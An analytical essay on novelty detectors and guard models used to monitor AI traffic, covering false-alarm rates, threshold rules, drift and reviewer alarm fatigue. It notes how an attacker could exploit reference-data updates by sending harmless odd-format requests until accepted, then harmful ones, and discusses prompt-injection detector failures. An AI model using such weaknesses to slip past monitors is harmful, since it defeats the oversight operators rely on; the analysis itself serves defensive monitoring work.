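| With both | 39.2% | 97.8% | 1,968,000 | 502,000 |
| With the model's stated uncertainty | 34.0% | 1.1% | 1,001,000 | 294,000 |

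The Mahalanobis monitor flags harmless Swahili more than twice as often as it flags unforeseen failures, so an unfamiliar conversation it flags is less likely to be dangerous than an unfamiliar one chosen at random. Perplexity does better, and on these assumptions it adds recall with almost no loss of precision.

For the last row, the researchers asked a model trained to follow instructions how certain it was that a conversation was well-behaved, and used the answer as the novelty score. This method gets little attention in the paper. Unlike the other two scores, it concerns safety directly, which may be why it raised recall while hardly reacting to Swahili. However, it is erratic, and it lowered recall when added to the smallest Qwen guard model.

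These results don't estimate the false alarm rate on live traffic, which depends on the real system and is discussed later with designs for keeping alarms manageable. A developer with Swahili-speaking users, for example, would have Swahili in the reference data from the start. The guard model raised no alarms in 500 conversations, but by the rule of three this shows only that its false alarm rate is below 0.6% at 95% confidence. The researchers also did not check whether it would notice a harmful conversation in Swahili.

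### Folding harmless novelty back in

Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can remove false positives like those on Swahili "very easily". Once developers have confirmed that some flagged conversations are harmless, they can add them to the reference data, and similar ones will stop setting off the alarm. Adding 20 Swahili conversations cut the Mahalanobis monitor's false positive rate on Swahili from 98.4% to 7.6%, with average recall unchanged.

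It is surprising that 20 examples among tens of thousands have so much effect, and the covariance matrix explains it. Let N be the number of reference conversations, n the number of added samples and D² the squared distance from the reference average to the centre of the new group. If the samples sit close to that centre, then after the addition

new D² = D² / (1 + (n/N) D²)

Adding 20 conversations from a group to a reference set of 50,000 lowers the group's squared distance from 10,000 to 2,000. However far away the group was, its new squared distance cannot exceed the number of reference conversations divided by the number of additions, here 2,500. The additions barely move the average, but they greatly increase the variation that the detector treats as normal in that direction.

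The reply is therefore strong for large groups that recur. If 20 samples are enough and each takes two minutes to check, one reviewer could clear a new language or file format in 40 minutes and a dozen in a working day. The reply is much weaker for novelty that never forms a group. Swahili is one compact cluster that the experimenters knew about in advance. When the novelty is a stream of one-off oddities, a reviewer has no samples to add that would prevent the next alarm.

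Someone also has to establish that the samples are harmless. The researchers in the experiment did not need to check, because they had translated conversations already rated safe. In a live service, a person has to read the samples in Swahili and decide. Reviewing an alarm requires the same judgement, but a mistake here also trains the detector to ignore a danger.

Even correct additions can make dangerous inputs harder to detect, because the detector discounts everything that lies in the direction of the new samples. A dangerous conversation in Swahili is therefore discounted as much as a harmless one. The unchanged recall doesn't settle whether this matters, since the failure sets, judging by the published examples, are in English. The missing experiment is to translate the seven failure sets into Swahili and measure recall on them before and after the additions. An attacker could also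 exploit the practice by sending harmless requests in an odd format until the operator accepts it, then using the format for harmful ones.

### What an unfamiliarity score measures

The Swahili result fits the criticism by Li and colleagues that detectors built on classifiers answer the wrong question. Some of these detectors measure how far a classifier's internal features for an input are from those of the training data. Others measure how unsure the classifier is about which label to give. Neither is a test of whether the input came from a different source than the training data, let alone whether it is dangerous.

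Researchers measured the error that no feature-based detector could avoid. They trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar photographs, which gave it information that no real detector has. On difficult collections, it still could not fully separate the two. Even with features from a very large model trained on internet-scale data, its AUROC was more than five points below perfect.

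Another part of the error came from features irrelevant to the difference in question. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions that best separated the familiar photographs from one unfamiliar collection, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC rose by more than ten points on average. But the directions that helped with one collection made the detector worse on others. A detector built without examples of the danger can't distinguish the differences that matter from those that don't. A change of language produces a much larger Mahalanobis distance than a false report about a failed function call.

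Perplexity does not depend on a classifier trained for another job, but it has its own version of the problem. By Bayes' theorem, with p(x) for the probability of an input among all traffic,

P(dangerous | x) = P(dangerous) × p(x | dangerous) / p(x)

Almost all traffic is harmless, so a model of normal conversations approximates p(x), the denominator of the ratio p(x | dangerous) / p(x). A low p(x) raises the score of every rare input, harmless or not, and the detector has no estimate of p(x | dangerous) to separate the dangerous inputs from the harmless ones.

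Li and colleagues make the same point about novelty itself with a one-dimensional example. Familiar values follow a bell curve around 0, and unfamiliar ones follow a bell curve of the same width around 2. A perfect model of the familiar data, centred on 0, gives −3 a higher novelty score than 2, although −3 is far more likely than 2 to be familiar. Moving the model's centre far to the left makes it a very poor description of the familiar data but the best possible detector, because it then ranks values by how far to the right they lie. In their experiments, image models that described the familiar data better were often worse detectors.

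The obvious fixes had disappointing results. Researchers gave a classifier of keyboards and porcupines a third category for "anything else", trained on pictures of cups and skyscrapers. It put bottles and cans in that category but failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Training a model to be unsure about a broad set of outside examples improved detection on most tests, but lowered accuracy on familiar objects in altered images by more than ten points. That makes it a poor choice for an operator who wants the system to cope with harmless novelty.

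Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers, but the one language test gave a similar result. A model that labelled familiar sentence pairs with 96% accuracy classified more than 90% of the pairs from two unfamiliar collections as familiar.

Fang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that a learner with only familiar data cannot succeed against every possible kind of novelty, notably when unfamiliar inputs may overlap with familiar ones. They also identified conditions under which learning is possible. Li and colleagues later showed empirically that overlap can arise in trained models even where a person would see none. A model trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs features so like those of cats that the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 54%, barely better than chance.

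### Good ranking and few catches

AUROC averages over all thresholds, but an operator with a strict limit on false alarms cares only about the highest-scoring inputs. If 5% of harmless inputs score higher than every dangerous one and the rest score lower, AUROC is 95% but recall at a 1% false positive rate is zero. Harmless novelty can produce this pattern. In the invented service, it makes up 1% of traffic, and a detector that ranked all of it above the ten dangerous inputs could have an AUROC of 99% and still raise a million false alarms before catching a dangerous input.

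*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) shows how large the gap can be. It tests detectors for prompt injection, an attack in which text given to a language model contains instructions meant to override its operator's. These detectors are classifiers trained on labelled attacks, closer to guard models than to novelty detectors, so the figures apply here by analogy. Akinrele and Gowda trained them on 694 prompts and tested them on three collections from other sources.

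On the largest collection, 3,986 prompts divided equally between attacks and harmless text, a fine-tuned RoBERTa language model reached an AUROC of 84% and caught 10% of the attacks at a 1% false positive rate. In another collection, the harmless prompts were designed to include suspicious words such as "ignore". A simple word-frequency classifier had a higher AUROC there than the neural model DeBERTa, 92% against 88%, but DeBERTa caught more attacks at a 1% false positive rate, 35% against 23%. On the same collection, LLM Guard, an off-the-shelf commercial-style scanner, caught no attacks at a 1% false positive rate and 0.3% of them at a 5% rate. On the largest collection, however, LLM Guard was the best of the detectors compared at both rates.

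Akinrele and Gowda attribute the collapse mainly to poor calibration, meaning scores that do not match real probabilities, though they acknowledge that they ran no dedicated calibration study. This explanation doesn't quite fit their method, because they calculated recall at 1% by trying every possible threshold on the test data. That figure depends only on the order of the scores, so recalibration that keeps the order can't change it. The detectors must have ranked some harmless prompts above most of the attacks. Calibration is a separate problem that arises when an operator has to set the threshold before seeing the traffic, and it can fail as traffic drifts.

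These results are also a best case, because the thresholds were set after the tests. The numbers are small, since the collection with suspicious words has 339 harmless prompts, so a 1% limit allows only three false alarms.

### A more favourable result

Ganguly and colleagues report much better figures for a pure novelty detector called T3. It runs each prompt through three general-purpose embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. For each model, T3 computes four measures of how the prompt sits among its nearest neighbours in the reference data. It then fits a statistical model to these twelve numbers for safe prompts and flags prompts that fit badly. The embedding models were not trained to sort safe prompts from unsafe ones, so part of the criticism of classifier features does not apply to T3.

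On OffensEval, a collection of offensive posts, T3 caught 95% of the harmful examples while flagging 2.0% of safe prompts. The T3 paper reports this as a 37-fold improvement over what it calls the best baseline, which flagged 75.2% of safe prompts. But its results also include a stronger competitor, a commercial toxicity filter called Perspective API, which flagged 51.7%. On a second collection, T3 flagged 3.5% of safe prompts and Perspective API flagged 10.7%. On a third, Perspective API did better, flagging 14.1% while T3 flagged 17.2%.

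The bigger difficulty is that the safe and harmful prompts come from different sources. Under the published protocol, the safe prompts are a held-out part of the same collections of ordinary English instructions that supply the reference data, while many of the harmful prompts are tweets and online comments. A detector that only distinguished instructions from tweets would score very well, because the test contains no harmless tweets for it to flag by mistake.

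The multilingual results have the same gap. T3 learned only from English prompts, and on one benchmark it separated harmful prompts in more than a dozen other languages with an AUROC of roughly 98%. The T3 paper attributes this to a geometric signature of harm shared by all languages. But the test compares harmful Japanese prompts with safe English ones, so a detector that flagged everything in Japanese would do just as well. The Mahalanobis monitor in MOOD did roughly that with Swahili. T3 scores about as well on harmful English prompts, so it cannot rely on language alone. Testing it on harmless Japanese prompts would show how much of the multilingual result is due to language.

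In the published formulas, two of the four measures use the distance from a prompt to its neighbours in the test batch, so a prompt's score depends on the other prompts tested with it. The benchmarks test each harmful prompt alongside hundreds or thousands of others like it. In real traffic, few similar prompts would arrive with it, and its score could change.

T3's advantage narrows on tests that come closer to harmless novelty. On OR-Bench, which measures how often safety systems refuse harmless but difficult prompts, T3's better version had a false positive rate of 22.2% at 95% recall, against 14.8% for the guard model Llama Guard. On HarmBench and JailbreakBench, two collections of harmful requests and jailbreaks, T3 flagged between 45% and 67% of safe prompts at 95% recall, depending on the version.

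T3 did very well against a method that disguises harmful requests as a student's questions, flagging only 4.4% of safe prompts when set to catch 95% of harmful ones. In another experiment, Ganguly and colleagues used chatbot answers that people had preferred as reference data and tested whether detectors could pick out the rejected alternatives. Every method performed at about chance. They attribute this to the supposedly safe reference data, which contained a good deal of toxic text, and recommend careful curation. Safe and harmful text will often overlap in live traffic too, because a harmful request and a legitimate one can differ by a few words.

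## Where should the threshold be set?

Harmless and dangerous inputs get overlapping scores, so lowering the threshold to catch more dangerous inputs also causes more false alarms. Statisticians and engineers have several rules for choosing the threshold, which differ mainly in what the operator has to know beforehand.

### Weighing the costs

Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s for picking out signals in noise, starts from how much harm each kind of mistake does. The forum post *When should the fire alarm go off* uses a sprinkler system as an example. If the sprinklers stay off during a fire, the building may burn down, and if dust sets them off, the damage is smaller but happens more often.

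Let C_miss be the cost of missing a dangerous input and C_false the cost of a false alarm. The operator should flag an input x when the expected loss from ignoring it exceeds the expected cost of flagging it needlessly:

P(D | x) × C_miss > P(not D | x) × C_false

With p for the base rate, Bayes' theorem turns this into

P(x | D) / P(x | not D) > ((1 − p) / p) × (C_false / C_miss)

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often such an input occurs among dangerous inputs than among harmless ones. The first factor on the right is large because dangerous inputs are rare, and the second is small because a miss does much more harm than a false alarm.

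In the invented service with 100 million inputs a day, ten of them dangerous, p is 1 in 10 million. Suppose a false alarm costs $1, or two minutes of a reviewer's time at $30 an hour. If a miss costs $10 million, the two factors cancel and the threshold is 1, so the operator should flag any input that is more typical of dangerous traffic than of harmless traffic. If a miss costs $1 billion, the threshold falls to 0.01. The operator then flags almost everything, leaving out only inputs that are at least 100 times more typical of harmless traffic than of dangerous traffic.

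The invented detector flags 90% of dangerous inputs and about 1% of harmless ones, so an alarm has a likelihood ratio of about 90 and the absence of an alarm has one of about 0.1. The rule then gives these answers:

| Cost of a miss | Likelihood ratio needed | Inputs to review each day | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1,000 | None | 0 |
| $10 million | 1 | The 999,000 alarms | 4,160 |
| $1 billion | 0.01 | All 100 million | 417,000 |

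Only one alarm in 111,000 is real, but reading that many costs $111,000, which is worthwhile if it averts a $10 million loss. If the loss is $1 billion, the detector is useless, because the operator reviews every input whether or not it raises an alarm. Reviewing every input would also take 417,000 reviewers, and the $1 cost of a false alarm may not hold at that scale.

Doubling either the base rate or the cost of a miss roughly halves the threshold, and operators know neither number very well. An operator who doesn't know whether a miss would cost $10 million or $1 billion can't tell whether to hire 4,000 reviewers or 400,000.

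The likelihood ratio is also hard to estimate. A novelty detector cannot supply it because it has no estimate of what dangerous inputs look like. A guard model does produce a probability of danger, but that probability reflects the mix of examples in its training data. If a guard model trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe conversations rates a conversation 99.9% likely to be unsafe, and the base rate of unsafe conversations is 1 in 10 million, the real chance is about 1 in 10,000. Even that may be too high, because neural classifiers tend to be overconfident. Akinrele and Gowda consider this problem especially serious for security classifiers that must keep false positives low.

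An operator with test results can compare the expected cost of each setting without using the likelihood ratio. Nadler, Young and Fisher, in *Evaluation of Two Stage Crash Warning System on Inner City Busses*, do this for a hypothetical device that warns bus drivers about pedestrians. They assume that hitting a pedestrian costs $2 million, and that this happens in 10% of the threats the device misses, 0.1% of those it catches and 1% of false alarms. Over 100 miles with ten real threats, a strict setting catches eight, gives two false alarms and costs $456,000. A middle setting catches nine, gives three false alarms and costs $278,000. The loosest catches 9.9 on average, gives 20 false alarms and costs $439,800. Compared with the middle setting, it saves about $178,000 by catching more threats, but its extra false alarms add $340,000.

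### Fixing the false positive rate

Many operators would rather not put a number on how bad a catastrophe would be. In the 1930s the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proposed a rule that doesn't require weighing the harm of each kind of error or knowing the base rate: choose the highest false positive rate you can tolerate, then use the test with the highest detection rate within that limit. They proved that the best test again flags inputs whose likelihood ratio exceeds a constant, which the operator sets so that harmless inputs exceed it exactly as often as the limit allows.

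The operator still implicitly puts a price on a miss. If loosening the limit a little would catch one more dangerous input for every million extra false alarms at $1 each, an operator who keeps the limit where it is treats a miss as costing less than $1 million.

Builders of novelty detectors can follow only half of this rule. They can fix the false alarm rate on familiar inputs, as Feng and colleagues did at 1%, but they have no representative dangerous inputs on which to maximise recall. Yamada and colleagues criticise the common practice of setting the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, because it doesn't control how many unfamiliar inputs also pass. On one standard image benchmark, detectors set this way passed between 32% and 91% of unfamiliar pictures.

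Their own method, ASAT, limits the share of unfamiliar inputs it misses and, within that limit, flags as few familiar ones as it can. People label every flagged input and a random sample of the rest. If the sample is one in a hundred, each unfamiliar input in it counts as a hundred, which gives the operator an estimate of the misses. When dangerous inputs are rare, it takes many labels to find even one this way. In the invented service, the detector misses one dangerous input a day. Sampling 1% of unflagged traffic would add 990,000 labels a day, and the sample would include a missed dangerous input about once in 100 days.

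### Starting from the number of reviewers

An operator can also set the threshold according to how many alarms its staff can review. If 100 reviewers each check 240 alarms a day, the operator flags the 24,000 highest-scoring inputs each day. In practice, it could set the threshold from the previous day's scores, or have reviewers always take the highest-scoring case in the queue. This rule uses only the order of the scores, so it doesn't require a base rate, costs or accurate probabilities, and reviewers never get more work than they can do.

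The drawback is that recall can fall without anyone noticing. Suppose the top 24,000 scores all belong to unfamiliar inputs, and the dangerous ones look no stranger than the million harmless ones. The reviewers will then find a dangerous input about once every four days. If a product launch doubles the number of unfamiliar harmless inputs, they will find one about every eight days, although they still read 24,000 alarms a day.

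On the same assumptions, an extra reviewer costs $240 a day and finds a dangerous input about once every 417 working days. Increasing the budget to hire one is therefore worthwhile if averting one danger is worth more than about $100,000.

### Limiting the share of false alarms

The rules so far limit how many harmless inputs the operator flags, but a reviewer cares more about what share of the alarms are false. Statisticians call the expected share the false discovery rate. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) shows how to control it for any novelty score. One of its examples is fraud detection, where someone may have to review each flagged transaction by hand and contact the customer. The procedure works as follows.

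1. Split the clean reference data in two. Use one part to build the score and set aside the other part, n inputs, for calibration.
2. Score each new input and count the calibration inputs that look at least as unusual. The input's conformal p-value is (1 + that count) / (n + 1). With 999 calibration inputs, four of them at least as unusual, it is 0.005.
3. Collect the p-values for a batch of m inputs and sort them from smallest to largest.
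4. Choose a limit α, say 10%, and find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is no greater than αk/m. This step is called the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.
5. Flag the k inputs with the smallest p-values.

A familiar input is equally likely to fall at any rank among the calibration inputs, so its p-value is 0.01 or less at most 1% of the time. The fourth step adjusts the threshold according to how many inputs in the batch look unusual. In a batch of 100, a single odd input needs a p-value of 0.001 or less. If ten inputs are odd, the least unusual of them needs only 0.01 or less, because one false alarm among ten flags is within the limit.

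All the p-values depend on the same calibration data, so their errors are correlated, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also treats as the main challenge. If the calibration set happens to contain few extreme inputs, every new input looks more unusual than it should. Bates and colleagues proved that the false discovery rate stays within the limit on average over possible calibration sets, but an operator has only one set and may exceed the limit with it. By their formula, the 2,160 conversations that Feng and colleagues used to set a 1% false alarm rate leave the true rate anywhere from roughly 0.6% to 1.5%. Bates and colleagues also offer stricter p-values that hold for, say, 90% of operators. These reduce sensitivity somewhat; with 1,000 calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value rises from about 0.001 to 0.0046.

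Scale is a bigger obstacle because no p-value can be smaller than 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration conversations. With 2,160 calibration conversations, a daily batch of 100 million inputs and a 10% limit, the procedure flags either nothing or at least about 463,000 inputs.

The most important limitation for an AI operator is how the procedure defines a mistake. It tests whether an input comes from the same distribution as the reference data, so a harmless conversation in Swahili counts as a correct discovery. The invented detector already meets a 10% limit on mistakes, since 99,000 of its 999,000 alarms are on familiar inputs, yet only nine of the 999,000 point to real problems.

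An operator could make the guarantee apply to danger by calibrating on all harmless traffic, including novelties. To flag nine dangerous inputs in a batch of 100 million, it would need p-values of about 9 in a billion, and so at least 111 million calibration inputs. That many inputs from live traffic would include about 11 dangerous ones. The operator would have to find and remove them before calibrating, which is the task the detector was meant to do. Even then, the procedure would flag the nine only if they scored above nearly all the harmless novelties.

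### When the traffic drifts

A fixed false positive rate and a false discovery rate both depend on familiar inputs continuing to score as they did during calibration. Balachandran (2026) measured how badly this can fail in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a single-author preprint that covers 96 combinations of models and datasets for images, text and documents. A detector calibrated on training data to flag 10% of familiar inputs actually flagged 19.4%, while the same detector calibrated on fresh familiar data flagged 10.0%. The familiar data had changed mainly in its spread, and correcting for a shifted average did not reduce the error.

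A wider spread of scores multiplies the false-alarm rate by more at stricter thresholds. If the scores followed a bell curve, the widening that raises a 10% rate to 19.4% would raise a 0.1% rate to about 1.9%. The invented detector would then produce about 1.85 million alarms a day on familiar inputs instead of 99,000.

A detector that learns from live traffic without human labels can start treating familiar inputs as novel. Balachandran tested detectors that add a fixed fraction of each batch, the inputs that look most novel, to a list of novel examples. When a batch contains nothing novel, the detector adds familiar inputs anyway. Similar inputs then look novel in the next batch, so the detector adds more of them. When only 1% of inputs were unfamiliar and they arrived in bursts, familiar inputs soon made up more than 90% of the list, and the detector got worse in all 96 settings.

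Balachandran's alternative recalculates the threshold from recent unlabelled traffic and makes it stricter to allow for any novelty that traffic may contain. It kept the false positive rate below 10% in all 1,695 test conditions with substantial drift, but the stricter threshold reduced recall to a median of 67% of what a correctly calibrated threshold would have achieved.

Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. For example, an operator that allows a 10% false positive rate expects about 100 of 1,000 inputs to score above its old threshold, but today 145 do. Harmless traffic may have changed, and all 145 may be harmless. Alternatively, 50 of the 1,000 inputs may be intruders that look exactly like the most unusual tenth of familiar traffic, and the other 95 above the threshold may be the usual tenth of the remaining 950. The scores are identical in both cases, so any procedure that uses only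 scores has to set the same threshold in both. If it keeps false positives to 10% in the first case, it can flag only 100 of the 145, so in the second case it will catch only about 69% of the intruders.

In general, with α for the permitted false positive rate and π for the share of intruders, the most that a procedure without labels can be sure of catching is

α / (π + α(1 − π))

With α at 10%, the ceiling is 92% when novel inputs make up 1% of traffic and 53% when they make up 10%. The ceiling drops quickly at strict thresholds. In the invented service, 1% of traffic is novel and the detector flags 0.1% of familiar inputs, so the ceiling is about 9%, far below the 90% assumed in the example. The theorem describes the worst case, in which novel inputs resemble the tail of the familiar ones. Balachandran notes that detectors can do better on easier data.

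A person can tell the two cases apart by reading some of the 145 flagged inputs, so keeping a detector calibrated takes some of the reviewing time that also goes to its alarms. Collecting the labels also takes time. Yamada and colleagues guarantee ASAT's limit only while traffic is stable, and after a shift the method exceeds that limit until it has adapted.

### When people stop responding

These rules in effect assume that raising an alarm is enough to avert the danger. Weather forecasters have faced this problem too. In their standard model, a user should take precautions when the probability of a storm exceeds the cost of the precautions divided by the loss they would prevent. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) changed the model so that the share of users who comply depends on the warning threshold, and found that forecasters could make warnings more valuable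 by accounting for this when they set the threshold.

For an AI operator, let r be recall and q the chance that a reviewer acts correctly on a real alarm. The share of dangers averted is r × q. Lowering the threshold raises r, but if people respond less to alarms that are mostly false, it also lowers q. These response rates are illustrative:

| | Recall | Chance of response | Dangers averted |
|---|---|---|---|
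| Loose threshold | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| Strict threshold | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |

The loose threshold catches 50% more dangers than the strict one but averts far fewer. It would avert more only if reviewers still acted on more than 53% of its real alarms.

With f for the false positive rate, the expected cost per input becomes

p × C_miss × (1 − r × q) + (1 − p) × f × C_false

In the original rule, the threshold falls towards zero as the cost of a miss grows, until the operator flags everything. Here, when a miss is very costly, the first term dominates and the operator does best by maximising r × q. Lowering the threshold below the point where r × q peaks makes things worse, however costly a miss is. At $1 billion a miss and ten dangerous inputs a day, the loose threshold in the table loses $2.1 billion a day more than the strict one.

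Part of the fall in q comes from limited review capacity. If the 100 reviewers read their 24,000 alarms in order of arrival, they will read 2.4% of the 999,000 alarms the invented detector raises, so r × q cannot exceed about 2%, however alert they are.

Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) identified the same problem for car drivers in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. Because collisions are so rare, a warning device's precision can be quite low even if it detects most impending collisions and rarely gives a false alarm. Parasuraman and colleagues note that drivers dislike false warnings and argue that low precision can make such systems less effective.

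A driver can check a warning in about a second by looking at the road, while a reviewer may need two minutes to check an alarm about a conversation. This difference suggests that an operator should choose its threshold based on the precision that reviewers will tolerate, and accept whatever false positive rate results.

Nadler and colleagues make a similar point about their own cost figures. Finding the cheapest setting would be easy if drivers always reacted the same way, they write, but there is "every reason to believe" that reactions change with the mix of true and false warnings. They also suspect an opposite effect: drivers who trust a device because it rarely gives false alarms may stop watching for themselves, which would make a miss more dangerous. If AI operators behave the same way, a strict threshold could lead them to drop other checks, losing some of the benefit of the higher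 q.

### How many false alarms is a catastrophe worth?

Some people would accept almost any number of false alarms to avert a catastrophe. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes their case. A boy warns of a 5% chance of a wolf, and the villagers call him an alarmist when they find none. He answers that he was only estimating a probability, and that a false alarm does much less harm than a missed wolf. He is right according to signal detection theory. If his estimates are accurate, the villagers will make an average of nineteen wasted trips for every wolf, and the trips are worth making if a wolf does more than nineteen times the harm of a wasted trip. For a catastrophe that kills many people, the acceptable number of false alarms per real one could run to millions. Defenders of this view can add that an operator can hire more reviewers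 or train them better, but can do nothing about a danger that never set off an alarm.

The opposing view is that an alarm prevents nothing if people ignore it. On the second day of the parable, some of the villagers stay in bed. The boy's estimate is as good as it was on the first day, but when he weighed the consequences of raising the alarm, he assumed that people would come. Each false alarm therefore wastes a trip and also makes people less likely to respond to the next real alarm.

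That hidden cost grows with the size of the catastrophe. Suppose the detector raises nine real alarms a day, each worth $1 billion if somebody acts on it, and 1,000 extra false alarms a day lower the chance of a response by a tenth of a percentage point. The expected loss is $9 million a day, or $9,000 for each false alarm that seemed to cost $1. If the stakes are ten times higher, so is the hidden cost, which means the size of the catastrophe cannot by itself justify more false alarms. This seems to me the weak point in the boy's argument when people have to respond.

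The argument is much stronger when no person has to respond. Like a sprinkler system, a detector that automatically blocks a request or sends it to a fallback model has a response rate near 100% at any threshold, so the original rule applies and high stakes do justify many false alarms. False alarms then disrupt users instead, and users' complaints may lead the operator to loosen the detector.

Where reviewers do have to act, the two sides disagree about whether lowering the threshold raises recall faster than it reduces the response rate. If it does, a lower threshold averts more dangers, but if the response rate falls faster, it averts fewer. An operator could measure this, but only by observing its reviewers at more than one alarm rate.

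## Do people ignore alarms that are mostly false?

Psychologists have measured how people respond to false alarms, usually by giving students a simulated control panel and varying the share of alarms that are real. The students act on fewer alarms as that share falls, but the drop is much smaller when they can check an alarm before deciding. Studies of air traffic controllers and of people in the path of tornadoes conflict on whether false alarms have the same effect outside the laboratory.

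### Experiments with unreliable alarms

The usual starting point is *Cry Wolf*, a 1984 book by the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz. He warned volunteers to expect an electric shock and then called it off, and they showed weaker physical signs of fear at the next warning. People who are less afraid may still act on a warning, so later researchers counted how often people responded.

In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993), 138 students worked on computer tasks while alarms interrupted them. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms that was likely to be true, which is called probability matching. The other 10% responded to all of the alarms or to none. Alarm urgency and the difficulty of the main task changed response rates only modestly. The published version is Bliss, Gilson and Deaton's *Human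 Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995).

Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are real is a poor strategy for somebody who cannot tell real alarms from false ones. If 25% of alarms are real and a student responds to a random quarter of them, the student makes the right choice 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 62.5% of the time and catches only a quarter of the real alarms. Ignoring every alarm would be right 75% of the time, and responding to every alarm would catch all the real ones.

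Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested a wider range of alarm precision, from 10% to 90%. Across four experiments, 256 participants ran a simulated chemical plant. About six containers a minute passed a control station, where a red light marked those the alarm system judged faulty. Participants had five seconds to send each container for rework or let it go, while also doing arithmetic to order supplies. They earned two points for a right decision, lost two for a wrong one, and were paid according to their points. The alarm always flagged 80% of faulty containers and 40% of good ones. The researchers varied precision by changing only the share of containers that were faulty, and they told participants how often the alarm was right.

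Participants in the first experiment had no way to check an alarm. By the second round, those whose alarms had 10% precision acted on about 16% of them, and those with 70% or 90% precision acted on almost all. They couldn't tell real alarms from false ones, so they presumably acted on both at about the same rate. On that assumption, participants using the same detector would have reworked about 13% of faulty containers at the lowest precision and nearly 80% at the highest.

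Participants varied widely around these averages. Of the 35 whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them and another 16 responded to some. The remaining three responded to nearly every alarm, including one person for whom nine in ten were false.

Low precision can also slow people's responses. In a laboratory study, *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) measured how quickly people responded to warnings. According to Manzey and colleagues' summary, people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of warnings were real, but slowly when only 25% were.

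The other three experiments by Manzey and colleagues let participants check an alarm against reliable data before deciding, at some cost in time.

| Experiment | Participants | Checking an alarm | Behaviour when one alarm in ten was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | Impossible | Acted on about 16% by the second round |
| 2 | 80 | About 8 seconds | Checked almost all |
| 3 | 60 | About 14 seconds | Still mostly checked; one person in 12 ignored more than 80% |
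| 4 | 60 | As in experiment 2, plus a third task | Ignored most; three people in 12 ignored more than 90% |

The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared in the second experiment, and nearly doubling the time a check took did little to bring it back. Participants with the least precise alarms made correct decisions on 98% of alarms, compared with 87% for those with the most precise alarms, because people who trusted the alarm stopped checking it. Checking reduced the number of supply orders participants completed, to an average of about 61 in the three groups with the least precise alarms, compared with 75 when checking was impossible.

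Adding a third task undid part of the benefit. Most participants still checked alarms that were right 30% or 50% of the time, but they ignored most of those that were right 10% of the time. These results suggest that reviewers are more likely to check alarms if they have time to read the flagged conversations and no other duties.

### When an alarm is worse than none

An imperfect alarm can also make people perform worse than they would without it. In 2007 Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon combined results from earlier experiments and estimated that this happens when the alarm's reliability is below about 70%. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), Wickens and Colcombe put the threshold at about 75% and add that people may keep depending on an automated aid below that level, even when they would do better to ignore it.

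People can also make poor use of accurate aids. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants judged whether a signal was present, with help from a fairly accurate aid that stated how certain it was each time. They performed about as well as the least efficient strategies the researchers modelled, and pairs of people working together combined their judgements much better. Showing reviewers a confidence score may therefore not be enough to make them trust the right alarms. However, Manzey and colleagues cite evidence from other experiments that alarms indicating how likely a danger is improve decisions when people have no other information.

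The 70% figure comes from experiments in which dangerous events are common, so it cannot serve as a minimum standard for novelty detectors in a service where one input in 10 million is dangerous. Reliability in these experiments means roughly the share of all judgements that are correct, whereas precision is the share of alarms that are real. In the service with 100 million inputs a day, the invented detector judges 99% of them correctly, but only one of its alarms in 111,000 is real. A detector that never raised an alarm would be wrong about only ten inputs a day. One that judged 75% of dangerous inputs and 75% of harmless inputs correctly would be at Wickens and Colcombe's crossover and would raise about 25 million alarms a day, of which seven or eight would be real.

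### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

The psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means relaxing when it is silent. He argued that false alarms mainly reduce compliance and that misses mainly reduce reliance.

The first experiment by Manzey and colleagues fits his account. In the three groups with the least precise alarms, between 50% and 90% of alarms were false, yet every participant trusted the green light, which was correct at least 86% of the time. Trust in the green light broke down only where it was wrong more often than right, and even there only two people of ten abandoned it completely. Other experiments had different results. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) found that false alarms weakened reliance as well as compliance. The difference may depend on which errors people notice, since Wickens and Colcombe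 mention evidence that dependence on an aid varies with how obvious its errors are.

If Meyer is right, compliance with a novelty detector on heavy traffic should be low, because nearly all its alarms are false. Reliance should be high, because the detector is almost always right when it stays silent. The invented detector misses only one dangerous input among the roughly 99 million it does not flag. Staff could end up dismissing the alarms and also skipping other checks because the detector is running. They would be unlikely to learn from its misses, since they usually don't see the conversations it missed.

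If Dixon and his colleagues are right, staff would lose trust both in the alarms and in the absence of an alarm as a sign that nothing is wrong. That would hurt the detector's reputation but might keep people looking elsewhere for problems.

### Is ignoring an alarm a mistake?

People might ignore alarms because their attention fails, or because ignoring them is a reasonable use of limited time. The first experiment by Manzey and colleagues supports the second explanation. Responding to a false alarm and ignoring a true one affected the score equally, so a participant who could not check an alarm did best by ignoring it whenever precision was below 50%. Ignoring alarms also left more time for the sums, and the groups with imprecise alarms completed more orders.

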